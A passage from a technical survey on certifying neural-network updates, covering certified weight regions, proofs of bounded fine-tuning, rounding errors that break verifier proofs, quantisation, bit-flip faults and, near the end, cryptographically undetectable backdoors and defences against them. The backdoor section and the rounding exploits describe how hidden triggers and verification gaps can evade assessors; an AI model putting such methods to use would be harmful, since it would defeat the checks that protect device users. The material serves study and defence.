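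The researchers got much better results when they used a little data from the second task to choose the region. Freezing 82.5% of the weights and leaving free those most important to the new digits raised accuracy on those digits to 73%, though results varied widely between runs. Freezing 95% reduced it to 7% or less. A guarantee about the old task can therefore prevent most of the learning an update is meant to achieve, unless the maker knows roughly what the update will involve. Computing time was less of a problem. Training on two tasks took 43 seconds, including 13 to find the region, compared with 16 seconds for ordinary training.

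In the hate speech test, five existing language models turned each comment into a list of numbers, and a single trainable layer classified it. The requirement applied to accuracy on the first collection, averaged over the two classes. Keeping the weights in the region sometimes slightly lowered accuracy on the new collection, but some results matched or beat those of a model trained with elastic weight consolidation, a method that penalises changes to important weights but provides no guarantees. The multilingual test results were also broadly comparable with that method's.

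These language experiments, like those on photographs, kept most of the network frozen. If ten layers each multiply a signal by a weight between 0.9 and 1.1, the result can be from 0.35 to 2.59 times the signal's original size, and interval bounds widen such ranges further. In deep networks, the search may allow almost no change to the weights in the early layers. That would seriously limit a retinal classifier that has to adapt to a new camera, because the layers that process the raw image may need to change.

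### How far an average guarantee reaches

The requirement concerns average performance over a population of cases, but the maker can measure it only on a sample. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues allow for this with Hoeffding's inequality. With probability at least 1 − β,

true average error ≤ worst-case error on the sample + √(ln(1/β) / 2N),

where N is the number of cases. Suppose 92% of 10,000 cases stay correct throughout the region. At 95% confidence the allowance is 1.2 percentage points, so every network in the region is at least 90.8% accurate on the population. With 1,000 cases the allowance is 3.9 points, and getting it down to 0.1 points takes about 1.5 million.

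As with the rule of three, the cases must be independent, come from the population where the device will work, and play no part in choosing the region. The paper's outline of the algorithm uses one data set both to train the network and to find the region, so a certificate would need a fresh data set for the final check.

Even then, the guarantee covers overall accuracy rather than each input. A network with a guaranteed accuracy of 90% can be wrong about one patient in ten, including patients whom the old version got right. The interval calculation identifies which test cases every network in the region gets right. An assessor could check whether the others include many cancers, for example, or set separate requirements for cancers and healthy scans. The maker still has to test how well the updated network does its new job, because the guarantee does not cover that.

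### A safe action in every listed state

If someone can list every dangerous situation, a certified region can guarantee safe behaviour in each one, not just on average. In *SafeAdapt*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) applied the method to networks that choose actions in small grid worlds. They listed every state in which at least one action was unsafe, then computed a region of weights within which the network chooses a safe action in every such state.

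Their test adds up the probabilities that the network assigns to the safe actions. If there are k safe actions and their total probability is above k/(k + 1), the most likely safe action has a probability above 1/(k + 1), and all the unsafe actions together have a probability below 1/(k + 1). The network takes the most likely action, so that action must be safe.

In one of these worlds, an agent must cross a frozen lake without falling into holes. The researchers trained it on one layout and then on another. After unrestricted training, it still chose a safe move in 88% of the dangerous states in the old layout, but only 10% of its runs there were safe. With elastic weight consolidation, the figures were 94% and 60%. With the weights confined to the certified region, both were 100%. All three agents learned the new layout perfectly. On the largest grid (8 × 8), the confined agent did slightly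 worse on the new task.

The collision-avoidance networks take continuous measurements, so nobody could list all their states. A program could instead divide the measurements into small ranges and combine these with the ranges for the weights, since interval arithmetic can handle both. However, the bounds would be looser and the certified region probably smaller.

### Edits that preserve predictions

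*Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (Eamaz and Soltanalian, 2026) gives an upper limit on how often a large family of edits can change a model's predictions. The edits include flipping the signs of weights and setting weights to zero. The main experiments change only the last layer, which gives a score to each possible next token.

Suppose the winning token leads a rival by 3 points. If the permitted edits can lower the winner's score by at most 1.2 and raise the rival's by at most 1.5, no combination of them can close the gap. The researchers can therefore certify all the combinations by adding up the largest effect of each edit, without trying them.

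The researchers selected 27,550 weights in OLMoE-1B-7B, a language model, whose signs could flip in any combination. They then tested this family of variants on 8,192 new passages, counting a passage as a failure if they could not rule out that some combination changed a required prediction. They counted 4 failures with one setting for compressing the model's working memory and 6 with another. From these counts, they bound the risk of failure on a new passage from the same source at 0.217% and 0.260%. For SmolLM2-1.7B, with 21,874 weights, the bounds were 0.121% and 0.292%.

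Choosing editable weights by size worked much less well than choosing them with the margin calculation. On SmolLM2, at a permitted risk of 1%, the margin calculation certified a family of 32,768 weights, while choosing by size failed for every number of weights the researchers tried. The guarantee can depend on the rest of the system. On GPT-2, an older language model, 50,623 sign changes were safe with mild compression of the working memory, but only 38,783 were safe across all five settings tested.

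These certificates suit pruning and similar changes that should not alter behaviour. Like equivalence proofs, they are less useful for updates that correct errors. A locally invariant domain lets individual predictions change as long as the requirement still holds.

### Proofs that an update stays within a limit

A maker may want to show that an update was limited without revealing the weights. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, use zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The maker first publishes commitments, short codes that tie it to the old and new weights. It can then prove one of three limits on the difference between them:

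- a norm limit, on the square root of the sum of the squared changes
- a rank limit, which means that a few simple patterns make up the whole change to a matrix
- a sparsity limit, on how many weights have changed.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, and proved that the update met a mixture of these limits across the model's different parts. The 1.7-megabyte proof took 6.2 minutes to produce and 10.5 milliseconds to check. In separate tests, their prototype rejected all 500 updates that broke a rank limit, all 500 that broke a sparsity limit, and 498 of 500 whose norm was 1.5 times the limit.

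The norm check looks weaker than this result suggests. It adds up all the weight changes with random signs, repeats this 40 times, and accepts the update if every total is small enough. With the paper's settings, the cut-off is about 4.4 times the norm limit. If only one weight changes, every total has the same size as that change, so the check would accept a change up to about 4.4 times the limit. It should also accept most updates spread over many weights at 1.5 times the limit, which is hard to reconcile with the 498 rejections.

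Even a perfect check would not show that an update is safe. In the original six-weight alarm, changing one weight from −1 to −1.1 silences the alarm at high readings. This update has a norm of 0.1 and a rank of 1. Swapping the two units is harmless but has a norm of about 3.2. A norm limit of 0.5 would therefore allow the update that silences the alarm and forbid the harmless swap.

*In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger example. The researchers updated language models with 4-bit weights, moving each weight so little that rounding would return it to its released value. The models still learned 83% to 99% of a set of new facts. In one failed run, the weights stayed within these limits, but the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, reached 2.1 million, whereas a working model typically scores in the tens. The researchers do not claim that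 tests of the released model remain valid for an updated one.

A norm limit can guarantee something about behaviour if the maker also knows how strongly the outputs respond to the weights. In the alarm, the outgoing weight that changed multiplies a number as large as 7, and the output can move by up to 0.5 before any decision changes. That weight can therefore safely move by up to 0.5/7, or about 0.071, if the others stay the same. A useful figure is much harder to find for a large network. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) derives a similar bound on a language model's rate of unsafe answers, but does not estimate the constants in it, and calls the bound "not a safety certificate". Such a bound also limits how much an update can improve behaviour.

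### From a limit on weights to a device certificate

Shang and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs limit how much the weights change, not how the model behaves. Before a device authority could rely on such a proof, the limit would have to keep the weights within a region where every network meets the device's safety requirements. The authority could recheck a proposed box, which gives each weight a range, without repeating the search that found it. A program could then check every weight in each update against its range. If the maker wanted to keep the weights secret, it would need a proof that each weight is within its own range, and the three limits do not cover these separate ranges.

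Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that certified regions could support updates planned in advance with a regulator, as in a predetermined change control plan for a medical device. The regulator would still need separate requirements for dangerous errors and for important groups of patients, with enough fresh cases for each. It would also need evidence that those cases match the places where the device will be used, and tests of whatever the update is meant to improve.

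The certificate must also apply to the network as the device runs it. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) distinguishes the theoretical network that verifiers analyse, whose weights are exact real numbers, from the one a device runs. Rounding can leave a weight outside its certified range even after projection. A computer that stores 1.1 as an ordinary 32-bit number stores about 1.10000002, which is just outside the alarm's certified range. The maker therefore has to leave a small margin inside each limit, or prove the requirement for the rounded arithmetic the device uses.

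## Small networks checked in the arithmetic they run in

A proof that assumes a neural network computes with exact real numbers may not hold for the network in a device, which computes with a limited number of digits and rounds many of its results.

The order in which a computer adds 32-bit floating-point numbers can change the result. These numbers have 24 significant binary digits, so they can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴ (16,777,216), but 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴. Computing 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right therefore gives 0, while subtracting first and adding the 1 last gives 1. With 64-bit numbers, both orders give 1. Each unit in a neural network adds up a list of products, and the processor, the software library and even the number of inputs processed together can change the order of the additions.

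### Proofs that rounding can break

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, turned these small discrepancies into counterexamples. They tested MIPVerify, a complete verifier meant to prove that slight changes to an image cannot alter a network's classification. They dimmed each image until the proof only just succeeded, then used the verifier to find the permitted change that came closest to altering the classification. They then added random noise of about two ten-millionths of the brightness range. In 82 of 320 cases, the network's classification changed for an image that the proof covered.

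The 320 cases came from computing the same networks on 64 images with five methods of convolution, the step in which an image network applies one small set of weights across the whole picture. Winograd convolution, which is fast but has larger rounding errors, failed in 32 of its 64 cases, and the other methods each failed in 8 to 18. Because the researchers searched for borderline images, these figures do not measure how often rounding causes errors in normal use, but they do show that the verifier was unsound for the networks as they ran. A small safety margin may not be enough, because later layers can amplify a rounding error by any factor.

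*No Soundness in the Real World* demonstrates this amplification. The researchers added units that compute sums like 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ to a classifier of handwritten digits, and connected them so that an unexpected total changed the answer. On a graphics processor, one version's accuracy was 0.11% when it classified images one at a time and 98.11% when it classified them in groups of ten. A checksum of the weights would not reveal the difference, because they were identical in both cases.

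*No Soundness in the Real World* tested eight verifiers, and all of them missed the fault that depended on whether the network ran in 32-bit or 64-bit precision. They also missed the hardest of three faults that depended on the order of additions, although that fault did not appear in any of the eight computing environments the researchers tried. The verifiers included β-CROWN, one of the methods in the α,β-CROWN program that Teuber and colleagues ran on the pruned aircraft networks.

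Interval bounds can be sound for a real device if the device always adds in the same order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding rule. The maker therefore has to fix and record these details. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), ONNX, a common file format for exchanging networks, leaves out too many of them, so some researchers verify the C code that runs the network instead. *TAO* (2025) mentions software libraries that give reproducible results but run more slowly and take more engineering work.

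### Rounding on purpose

Many devices use quantised networks, which can calculate with whole numbers. Tesla's self-driving chip, for example, stores a network's weights and data as 8-bit integers. Whole-number additions give the same total in any order, as long as no total is too large to store, which is why Jia and Rinard suggest quantisation as a remedy. Quantisation removes the uncertainty about what the device computes, but it also changes the network.

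A typical scheme stores a value as

integer = clamp(round(2ᶠ × value), lowest, highest),

where F is the number of binary digits after the point, and clamp replaces anything outside the permitted range with the nearest limit. With four bits, two of them after the point, the scheme can store multiples of 0.25 from −2 to 1.75.

The one-weight alarm from the previous section sounds when w·x is at least 2.4, and it should sound at readings of 3 or more. If training produces a weight of 0.85, the alarm works, because 0.85 × 3 is 2.55. The four-bit scheme rounds the weight to 0.75, which gives 2.25 at a reading of 3, so the alarm stays silent. A third binary digit after the point would fix this, since the weight would then round to 0.875. Clamping can change a weight more than rounding does, as when the four-bit scheme stores 2.3 as 1.75.

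*QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) bounds the error that quantisation causes. The program of the same name tracks the difference between the original and quantised networks layer by layer, as ReluDiff does for other updates. It also accounts for the rounding of each hidden unit's output, which adds an error of up to half a step. In a tiny example, rounding only the weights changed the final output by at most 0.044, and rounding the hidden units' outputs as well raised this to 0.067.

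If the resulting bound is too loose, QEBVerif describes both networks as one set of equations and inequalities and passes it to Gurobi, a commercial solver. In principle this gives an exact answer, but Gurobi itself calculates with rounded numbers. MIPVerify also uses Gurobi, so QEBVerif may share some of MIPVerify's weaknesses.

The program's fast first stage works well only for small regions and fairly precise weights. Zhang, Song and Sun tried it on one of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, with 25 tasks for each size of region. With 10-bit weights, the more accurate version of this stage proved all 25 tasks for the smallest regions and 5 for the largest. With 6-bit weights, it proved 10 for the smallest regions and none for the largest. A task may go unproved because the rounding error is too large, or only because the bound is too loose.

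*Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, November 2026) improved the bounds for small regions. Its method uses zonotopes, as VeryDiff does, but follows the two networks separately and subtracts the results at the end. It treats rounding and clamping as one operation, so each unit adds one unknown to the calculation instead of two. It also rules out values that the unit cannot produce, such as negative ones. The researchers tested the method on ten aircraft networks with 6, 8 and 10 bits.

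| Size of input region | Average width of error bounds, new method | QEBVerif's fast stage |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| Second smallest | 4.7 | 14.9 |
| Middle | 111.9 | 74.0 |
| Largest | 705.6 | 435.0 |

The networks' scores lie between −0.5 and 0.5, so even bounds with an average width of 1.4 are too wide to show that the advisory stays the same. For the second-largest regions, the new bounds differed by less than 0.3% between 6-bit and 10-bit networks, so most of their width must come from the method's approximations rather than from quantisation. A maker would have to split the regions or use an exact solver to get a useful proof.

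### Networks in which nothing rounds

In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) avoided most of these difficulties by using networks whose sums are exact. A language model had written 15 small networks from plain-language specifications, using the weight-space programming described earlier. Each network's weights were all set by a short Python program the model wrote, without any training data. The tasks included finding the weekday of a date, checking card numbers and detecting check in chess.

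The researchers' main result is a condition under which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic makes no rounding errors. For each unit, pick a step that is a power of two, such as 1 or 1/16, so that the bias and every product of an input and a weight are whole numbers of steps. Let p₁ to pₙ be the products and b the bias, all counted in steps. The condition is that, for every input in the domain,

|p₁| + |p₂| + … + |pₙ| + |b| ≤ 2²⁴.

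Every partial sum is then a whole number of steps no larger than 2²⁴, whatever the order of the additions. A 32-bit number can hold each sum exactly (unless the step itself is extremely large or small), so no rounding occurs. If every unit in every layer meets the condition, running the network on every possible input proves its behaviour for any order of additions.

The six-weight alarm stays well within the limit. At a reading of 10, the total is 10 + 2 = 12 for unit A, 10 + 3 = 13 for unit B and 8 + 7 = 15 for the output. Running the alarm on its 11 possible readings therefore proves it correct. In the faulty version, the computer stores −1.1 as a binary fraction with 23 digits after the point, so the step has to be 2⁻²³ and the output's total is about 132 million, far above the limit.

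Bhattacharjee and colleagues calculate the largest rounding error that could build up through a network's layers and compare it with the decision margin, which is the error needed to change the network's answer. Their network for reading Roman numerals has a total rounding error of at most 0.0088 and a margin of 0.5.

Some domains are too large to run in full. There are 10¹⁶ possible 16-digit card numbers, but the network only adds up a contribution from each digit, and many numbers lead to the same totals. A program that read the digits one by one and kept only the distinct combinations of totals found 145, and checked them all in about a tenth of a second.

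The researchers certified 12 of the 15 networks as exact on their stated domains. One of these, the weekday network, first needed a correction because the language model had written a constant as 4 instead of 5, which made the weekday off by one day for every date. A thirteenth network calculates income tax, and the researchers proved that its result is within $1.90 of the correct amount for incomes up to $2 million. The last two interpret noisy signals, for which no exact answer exists.

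The researchers also generated 30 new specifications with random details and gave each to a fresh session of Claude Opus 5.5. They certified 25 of the first attempts as exact. The other five were tax schedules. In one test run, these came within 11 cents of the right amount at every whole dollar, but the researchers could prove an error below $1 for only one. The 30 specifications came from four families of task, so the results are weak evidence about other kinds of network.

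### Where a certificate ends

The network for shortest paths shows how a proof can locate a failure that tests miss. It finds the distance from a starting point to every other point in a graph, which is a set of points joined by edges of known length. For each point, it stores a closeness, which is 4,096 minus the distance, or 0 if that would be negative. In each round, a point takes the larger of its own closeness and the best value offered by a neighbour:

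new closeness = max(own closeness, neighbour's closeness − edge length).

Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked this update on all 17 million combinations of whole numbers it could receive. They then proved by induction that the network is correct on graphs of any size for distances up to 4,096. Beyond that, the closeness stays at 0 and the network still returns 4,096. On a path with edges of length 5, the output is correct at hop 819, a distance of 4,095, but wrong at hop 820, a distance of 4,100. The researchers predicted this failure before they saw it, although the network had passed every test on graphs of up to 200 points. A device could treat an output of 4,096 as a warning.

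The certificates also depend on the hardware and software. They require at least 32-bit precision and the usual rounding rule for every multiplication and addition. Several common settings break this requirement:

- TF32, a reduced-precision format that some processors use to multiply matrices
- automatic use of 16-bit numbers
- "fast-math" options that rearrange calculations in lower precision
- convolution by the Winograd method or by fast Fourier transform (FFT), which produce different intermediate values.

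The shortest-path network is wrong from the first hop with 16-bit numbers, because the format cannot store 4,091 exactly. A software update could switch on one of these settings without changing any weights, so the maker would have to check both the settings and the weights after every update.

### Single-weight faults that tests missed

To compare proofs with tests, Bhattacharjee and colleagues made 200 altered copies of each of four networks, changing one weight in each copy by setting it to zero, reversing its sign, or adding or subtracting 1. They used the certificates to determine which copies were still exact, then counted how many of the others passed a test on 20,000 random inputs.

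| Network | Broken copies | Passed the random test |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit arithmetic | 186 | 0 |
| Weekday of a date | 172 | 1 |
| Routing of network addresses | 158 | 29 |
| Card-number check | 51 | 12 |

In total, 42 of the 567 broken copies passed testing. Testing worked well when a changed weight affected many inputs. In the routing network, a weight may affect only one route, which covers a small part of the 4.3 billion possible addresses. By the rule of three, 20,000 tests without a failure still allow a failure rate of up to 0.015%, or about 640,000 addresses.

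### Proofs about a whole journey

A controller acts repeatedly, and each action changes its next input, so a requirement may apply to a whole run instead of a single output. Gross checked such requirements with probabilistic model checking, which needs a model that lists every state of the environment, the actions available in each state, and the probability of each result. Once the network has fixed the action for each state, only the results of those actions are uncertain, and a program can calculate the probability that a run meets the requirement.

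Suppose that, in some state, the network's action reaches the goal with probability 0.6, ends in failure with probability 0.1 and otherwise leaves everything as it was. The probability p of eventually reaching the goal satisfies

p = 0.6 + 0.3p, which gives p ≈ 0.857.

The model checker Storm solves this kind of problem for all the connected states together instead of sampling simulated journeys, so it can't miss a rare failure that the model includes. A companion program builds the problem by running the network in every state the journey can reach. The result therefore reflects the rounding on the computer that runs this program, and it applies to the device if the device chooses the same actions.

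The simulated taxi from the first section shows why such a check can disagree with a test score. Its first network chose a poor move in most of the listed states, but those moves did not stop the taxi from meeting the fuel requirement. After the edit, 98.4% of the moves were optimal, which left at most about 110 states with a wrong move. At least one of those states was on the taxi's route, and the taxi could no longer meet the requirement.

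After Storm found the fault, Gross gave the language model the calculated probability, a sample of states with the network's moves, and one simulated journey. This feedback did not identify which moves were wrong, but one round of edits repaired the network.

A proof of this kind also covers only the situations in its model. Gross took six networks written for two taxi jobs, each certain to finish both, and checked them on three jobs without changing any weights. Four were certain to finish the third job as well, and two never finished it. The largest model in the study had only 16,496 states, and someone had to describe all its rules correctly.

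### Why scans and camera images are harder

A proof can be possible even when a network has a very large number of possible inputs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues certified a network that checks completed Sudoku grids, of which there are 9⁸¹, because its weights follow a simple pattern that a program could check entry by entry. Trained weights rarely follow such a pattern. They also tend to use all the available digits, so they usually fail the 2²⁴ condition. The researchers' bound on accumulated rounding error would still apply, but it assumes the worst case in every layer and would probably be too loose for a deep image network.

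The missing specification is a bigger obstacle. A few lines of code can calculate the weekday of any date, but nobody has such a rule for recognising a tumour or a pedestrian. (Even an exact rule can be the wrong one. A proof would certify a network for an outdated tax schedule just as readily as for the current one.)

The input domain is also unclear for images. Someone can list all the dates in eight centuries, but not all the pictures that next year's scanner or a camera in heavy rain might produce. Verifiers of image networks, including those in Jia and Rinard's experiments, therefore usually take one image and prove only that the network's answer stays the same when each pixel changes by a small amount. If the answer for the original image is wrong, the proof guarantees the same wrong answer for all the altered images.

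The maker of an image-reading device can still deal with much of the rounding problem by fixing the processor, software library, number format and number of images processed together, and by running the final tests on the device itself. If the device uses whole-number arithmetic throughout, the maker can also require every copy to produce identical outputs on a stored set of images, so that any difference reveals a fault.

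## Weights altered by memory faults or by an attacker

Tests and proofs cover the weights that a maker submits for approval. If the weights change later, the device can detect this by comparing them with the approved ones. The comparison can't detect a fault that someone planted during training, because the approved weights already contain it.

### What a flipped bit does to a weight

Working memory usually stores each bit as a tiny electric charge. Radiation can disturb the charge and ageing cells can lose it. An attacker can sometimes use software to flip bits by disturbing neighbouring cells, an effect known as Rowhammer.

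The harm depends on the number format and on which bit flips. A 32-bit floating-point number has a sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. If the exponent bits spell the whole number E, the size of the weight is

(1 + fraction) × 2ᴱ⁻¹²⁷.

For 0.5, the fraction is 0 and E is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit gives 11111110, which is 254, so the weight becomes 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Flipping the last fraction bit would change it by only 0.00000006. Every weight between −2 and 2 has a 0 as its top exponent bit, so most weights in a typical network can jump like this. (Those from 1 to 2 in size turn into infinity or an undefined value.)

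In the usual 8-bit whole-number format, the top bit counts as −128. The number 3 is 00000011, and flipping its top bit gives 10000011, which is −128 + 3 = −125. The device multiplies these whole numbers by a fixed step to get the weights. If the maker chooses the step so that the largest weight in a layer is 127 steps, flipping one bit changes a weight in that layer by at most 128 steps, roughly the size of the largest weight. Quantised networks therefore avoid the enormous values that flips can cause in 32-bit networks, but a single flip can still change a decision.

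### Results from a proton beam and from simulations

*Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator* (Memon, Graczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a small computer board classified photographs while in a proton beam. The board's main memory had no error correction. The software stopped seven times, and the operators had to restart the program, reboot or reset the board, or cycle the power. On two other occasions, the classifier kept running but gave wrong answers.

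In the longer of those two events, the classifier got 61 images right and then answered "bird" 39 times in a row, although none of the ten test images showed a bird. The answer rate, system log and power readings all looked normal, as did a memory test that covered only 0.5% of the memory. The wrong answers continued until a scheduled reload of the model ended the observation, after about 0.9 seconds.

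The researchers could not tell whether the fault was in the weights or elsewhere. All nine events happened under a wide beam that also covered the memory chip, and none under a narrower one. However, the wide-beam runs all came after the narrow-beam runs, so accumulated radiation may have contributed.

A monitor that checks only whether the program is still running would miss this kind of failure. The device could instead periodically classify stored images with known answers. It would need several such images, because the faulty network would have classified a picture of a bird correctly.

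Beam tests are realistic but reveal little about what happens inside the chip (*Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults*, 2025), so researchers also simulate faults. In *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*, Ma and Bloom (2026) simulated particle strikes on 8-bit networks that predict numbers. About a third of the strikes flipped two or more neighbouring bits. Ma and Bloom measured how much longer a device could run before it had to reload a clean copy of its weights.

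| Protection | Gain in running time, if error may rise by 5% | Gain, if error may rise by 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error-correcting memory | 1.62 times | 1.07 times |
| Ma and Bloom's method | 2.04 times | 1.96 times |

Ma and Bloom's method trains the network so that each row of weights is close to a combination of a few fixed cosine waves. A corrupted weight then tends to stand out from the pattern, and the software estimates its proper value from the other weights in the row. Because the repaired weight is only an estimate, a proof about the original weights would not automatically apply to the repaired network.

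### What each protection catches

| Protection | How it works | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory | Stores check bits with each block of data | One flipped bit in a block, which it corrects, or two, which it detects | Bursts of three or more flips; wrong weights that a program wrote in the normal way |
| Three copies | Runs three copies and takes the majority answer | A fault in one copy | A fault that all the copies share |
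| Checksum of the weights | Compares a short number computed from the weights with a stored one | Almost any accidental change | Flips since the last check; an attacker who also replaces the checksum |
| Signed weights | The maker signs the file with a secret key, and the device checks the signature | Tampering with the file after the maker signs it | Flips after loading; faults in the file that the maker signed |
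| Range limits | Replace any unit's output outside its normal range with the nearest limit | Extreme values | Wrong values within the range |

Running three copies takes about three times the hardware, so designers often triplicate only the most important parts. In a neutron-beam test, *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026) triplicated the control circuits to keep communication with the chip working. Designers need to measure the effects of faults to choose what to protect. Ma and Bloom cite tests in which flipping a higher bit often did less harm than flipping a lower one, because later layers masked the larger change.

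A device can also apply a checksum to the calculation itself. In the six-weight alarm, unit A computes x − 2 and unit B computes x − 3 before the ReLU, so their total should be 2x − 5. At a reading of 4, they give 2 and 1, which add up to the expected 3. If a flip changes A's bias from −2 to 2, they give 6 and 1, and the device detects the fault because the total is 7 instead of 3. When the arithmetic involves rounding, the device must accept small differences, so it can miss small changes to the weights. Ma and Bloom also warn that radiation can corrupt unprotected checksums.

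Range limits can leave a device dangerous even when they work as intended. Unit B's output normally lies between 0 and 7. If a bit flip changes its bias from −3 to 3, the alarm never sounds. With B's output limited to 7, the alarm sounds at 10 but stays silent from 3 to 9. The limits also have no effect on the version with an outgoing weight of −1.1, because both units stay within their normal ranges. According to Ma and Bloom, range limits mainly suit classifiers and can harm networks that predict quantities, where the size of the internal values carries information.

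### Proving that a network tolerates bit flips

None of these protections guarantees that a bit flip will be harmless. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents BFAVerifier, a program that can prove a network will still meet a given requirement if up to a chosen number of bits are flipped in any one weight.

Flipping one bit can turn an 8-bit weight of 3 into 2, 1, 7, 11, 19, 35, 67 or −125. BFAVerifier covers the possible values with two ranges, one for negative numbers and one for the rest, instead of checking each value separately. It then carries these ranges through the layers together with the input ranges. If the bounds are too loose, it splits the ranges, and if that fails too, it passes the problem to Gurobi, with the same rounding risk as in QEBVerif.

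The researchers tested 8-bit versions of retrained ACAS Xu aircraft networks. They chose 55 pairs, each made up of a network and a requirement it met before any bits were flipped. They tested each pair with up to one, two and four flipped bits, which gave 165 tasks. BFAVerifier solved 147 of these, each within an hour. It found that the allowed flips could break the requirement in 133 tasks and proved that they could not in the other 14.

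Each of these networks has 13,305 weights, and for every requirement, the first stage of BFAVerifier verified an average of at least 98% of them as harmless. A maker could therefore keep the rest in better-protected memory. The dangerous weights were more common in the early layers, where an error affects all later layers.

Networks that read handwritten digits did much better. For two networks with 100 units per layer, BFAVerifier proved tolerance in 239 of 240 tasks and found a harmful flip in the remaining one. Each of these tasks concerned a single image, while the aircraft tasks covered ranges of encounters, so the results are not directly comparable.

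The proofs do not cover bit flips in two weights at once. An aircraft network has about 88 million pairs of weights, and Zhang and colleagues leave checking them efficiently to future work. This gap matters because a single particle can flip neighbouring bits in two adjacent stored weights.

### Why letting every weight vary is harder

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* proved in September 2026 that certifying a whole region of weights is hard in theory, even for networks without ReLU units. With fixed weights, such a network computes a linear function, which standard methods can check quickly. But if the weights can vary within ranges, checking it becomes complete for the complexity class ∃ℝ, which makes it as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution.

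The reason is again that successive weights multiply each other. Two of them turn an input x into w₁·w₂·x, which is linear if the weights are fixed but not if they can vary. Solvers such as Gurobi rely on linear constraints to encode ReLU networks, and the paper shows that no compact encoding of that kind exists for varying weights unless ∃ℝ = NP. The problem remains just as hard when the ranges allowed for the weights shrink as the network grows.

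The proof requires some stored weights to be used in more than one place, as in convolution. It is unknown whether the problem is equally hard when the network uses each weight only once, or when only one weight can vary. Bit flips in a single weight produce a short list of values, so an ordinary verifier can check each in turn. The hardness result matters more for analogue chips, in which every weight may be slightly wrong at once.

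### Hidden triggers that no efficient test can find

A company that sells a network to a manufacturer, or trains one for it, could hide a trigger in the network, and every copy would still have the approved checksum and a valid signature. The trigger in the radiotherapy study was simple enough for dense testing to find, but a supplier could hide one much better.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that no test running in time polynomial in the network's size can find certain backdoor triggers if standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

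"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" first describes a backdoor that an assessor cannot detect by running the network without seeing its weights. It relies on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The network contains a signature check and misbehaves only when part of its input is a valid signature for the rest, so a tester without the key would have to forge a signature to trigger it. The argument assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The backdoor can be added to any network, and it can survive further training. An assessor who can see the weights might notice the signature check, but still could not find an input that triggers it.

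The second result holds even if the assessor has all the weights and the training data, but it covers only networks with one hidden layer, whose weights are random and stay fixed during training. A dishonest supplier follows the agreed training procedure but uses hidden-layer weights that contain a secret pattern. To distinguish them from truly random weights, the assessor would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. For one type of network, this is a lattice problem, the kind on which much quantum-resistant encryption relies. For ReLU networks, it is sparse PCA, which involves detecting a faint pattern in random data.

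*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the second result does not carry over easily to ordinary deep networks, because their trained weights have no known random distribution to imitate. Other researchers have shown how to hide triggers in any network using indistinguishability obfuscation, but this technique is still impractical.

Later work has removed some of these limits. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes hidden triggers for a large class of deep networks. The backdoored weights are so close in distribution to honestly trained ones that even unlimited computing power would hardly help an assessor tell them apart. The triggers specifically make very different inputs produce unusually similar outputs.

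*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* gives another reason, independent of cryptography, why searching for triggers is hard. The search is for a small patch that makes the network choose the attacker's class for every image that carries it. A 3 × 3 patch of greyscale pixels has about 5 × 10²¹ possible versions, and confirming that any one of them works takes a proof about all images. The paper proves that, unless a widely held conjecture is false, no method can always determine whether such a patch exists with a manageable number of calls to an ordinary verifier. This result concerns the worst case, so many real networks may be much easier to check.

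### Defences that do not need to find the trigger

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a defender can sometimes remove a trigger without detecting it. The paper compares this to handwashing, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

One method for getting correct answers from a corrupted network works when the correct answers follow a known kind of rule. For example, if f multiplies by a fixed number and the results wrap around like hours on a clock, then f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for every r. If an attacker has corrupted the network's answers on only 1% of inputs, including x, the device can pick r at random, run the network on x + r and on r, and subtract the second answer from the first. Each of these inputs, taken on its own, is random, so each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, and their difference is wrong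 at most 2% of the time. Taking the majority of three attempts, each with a new r, reduces this to about 0.1%.

The researchers prove versions of this for correct answers that are close to linear functions, polynomials or shallow decision trees. They make no assumptions about the suspect network, but they need to know the form of the correct answers, which nobody knows for tumours in scans. They call their results preliminary.

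Another option is to run the network on several copies of the input, each with random noise added, and average the answers. The 2022 paper proves that this can neutralise triggers that change the input by much less than the noise does. But an attacker who knows the noise level can design a trigger that changes the input more. The 2024 paper adds that an attacker can corrupt the network's answers on all inputs near a chosen one.

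A customer could also supply the random numbers used in training and require proof that the supplier ran the agreed training program. That would stop the second kind of trigger from the 2022 paper. However, it helps only a customer who knows how to train the network and is paying for computing power rather than expertise.

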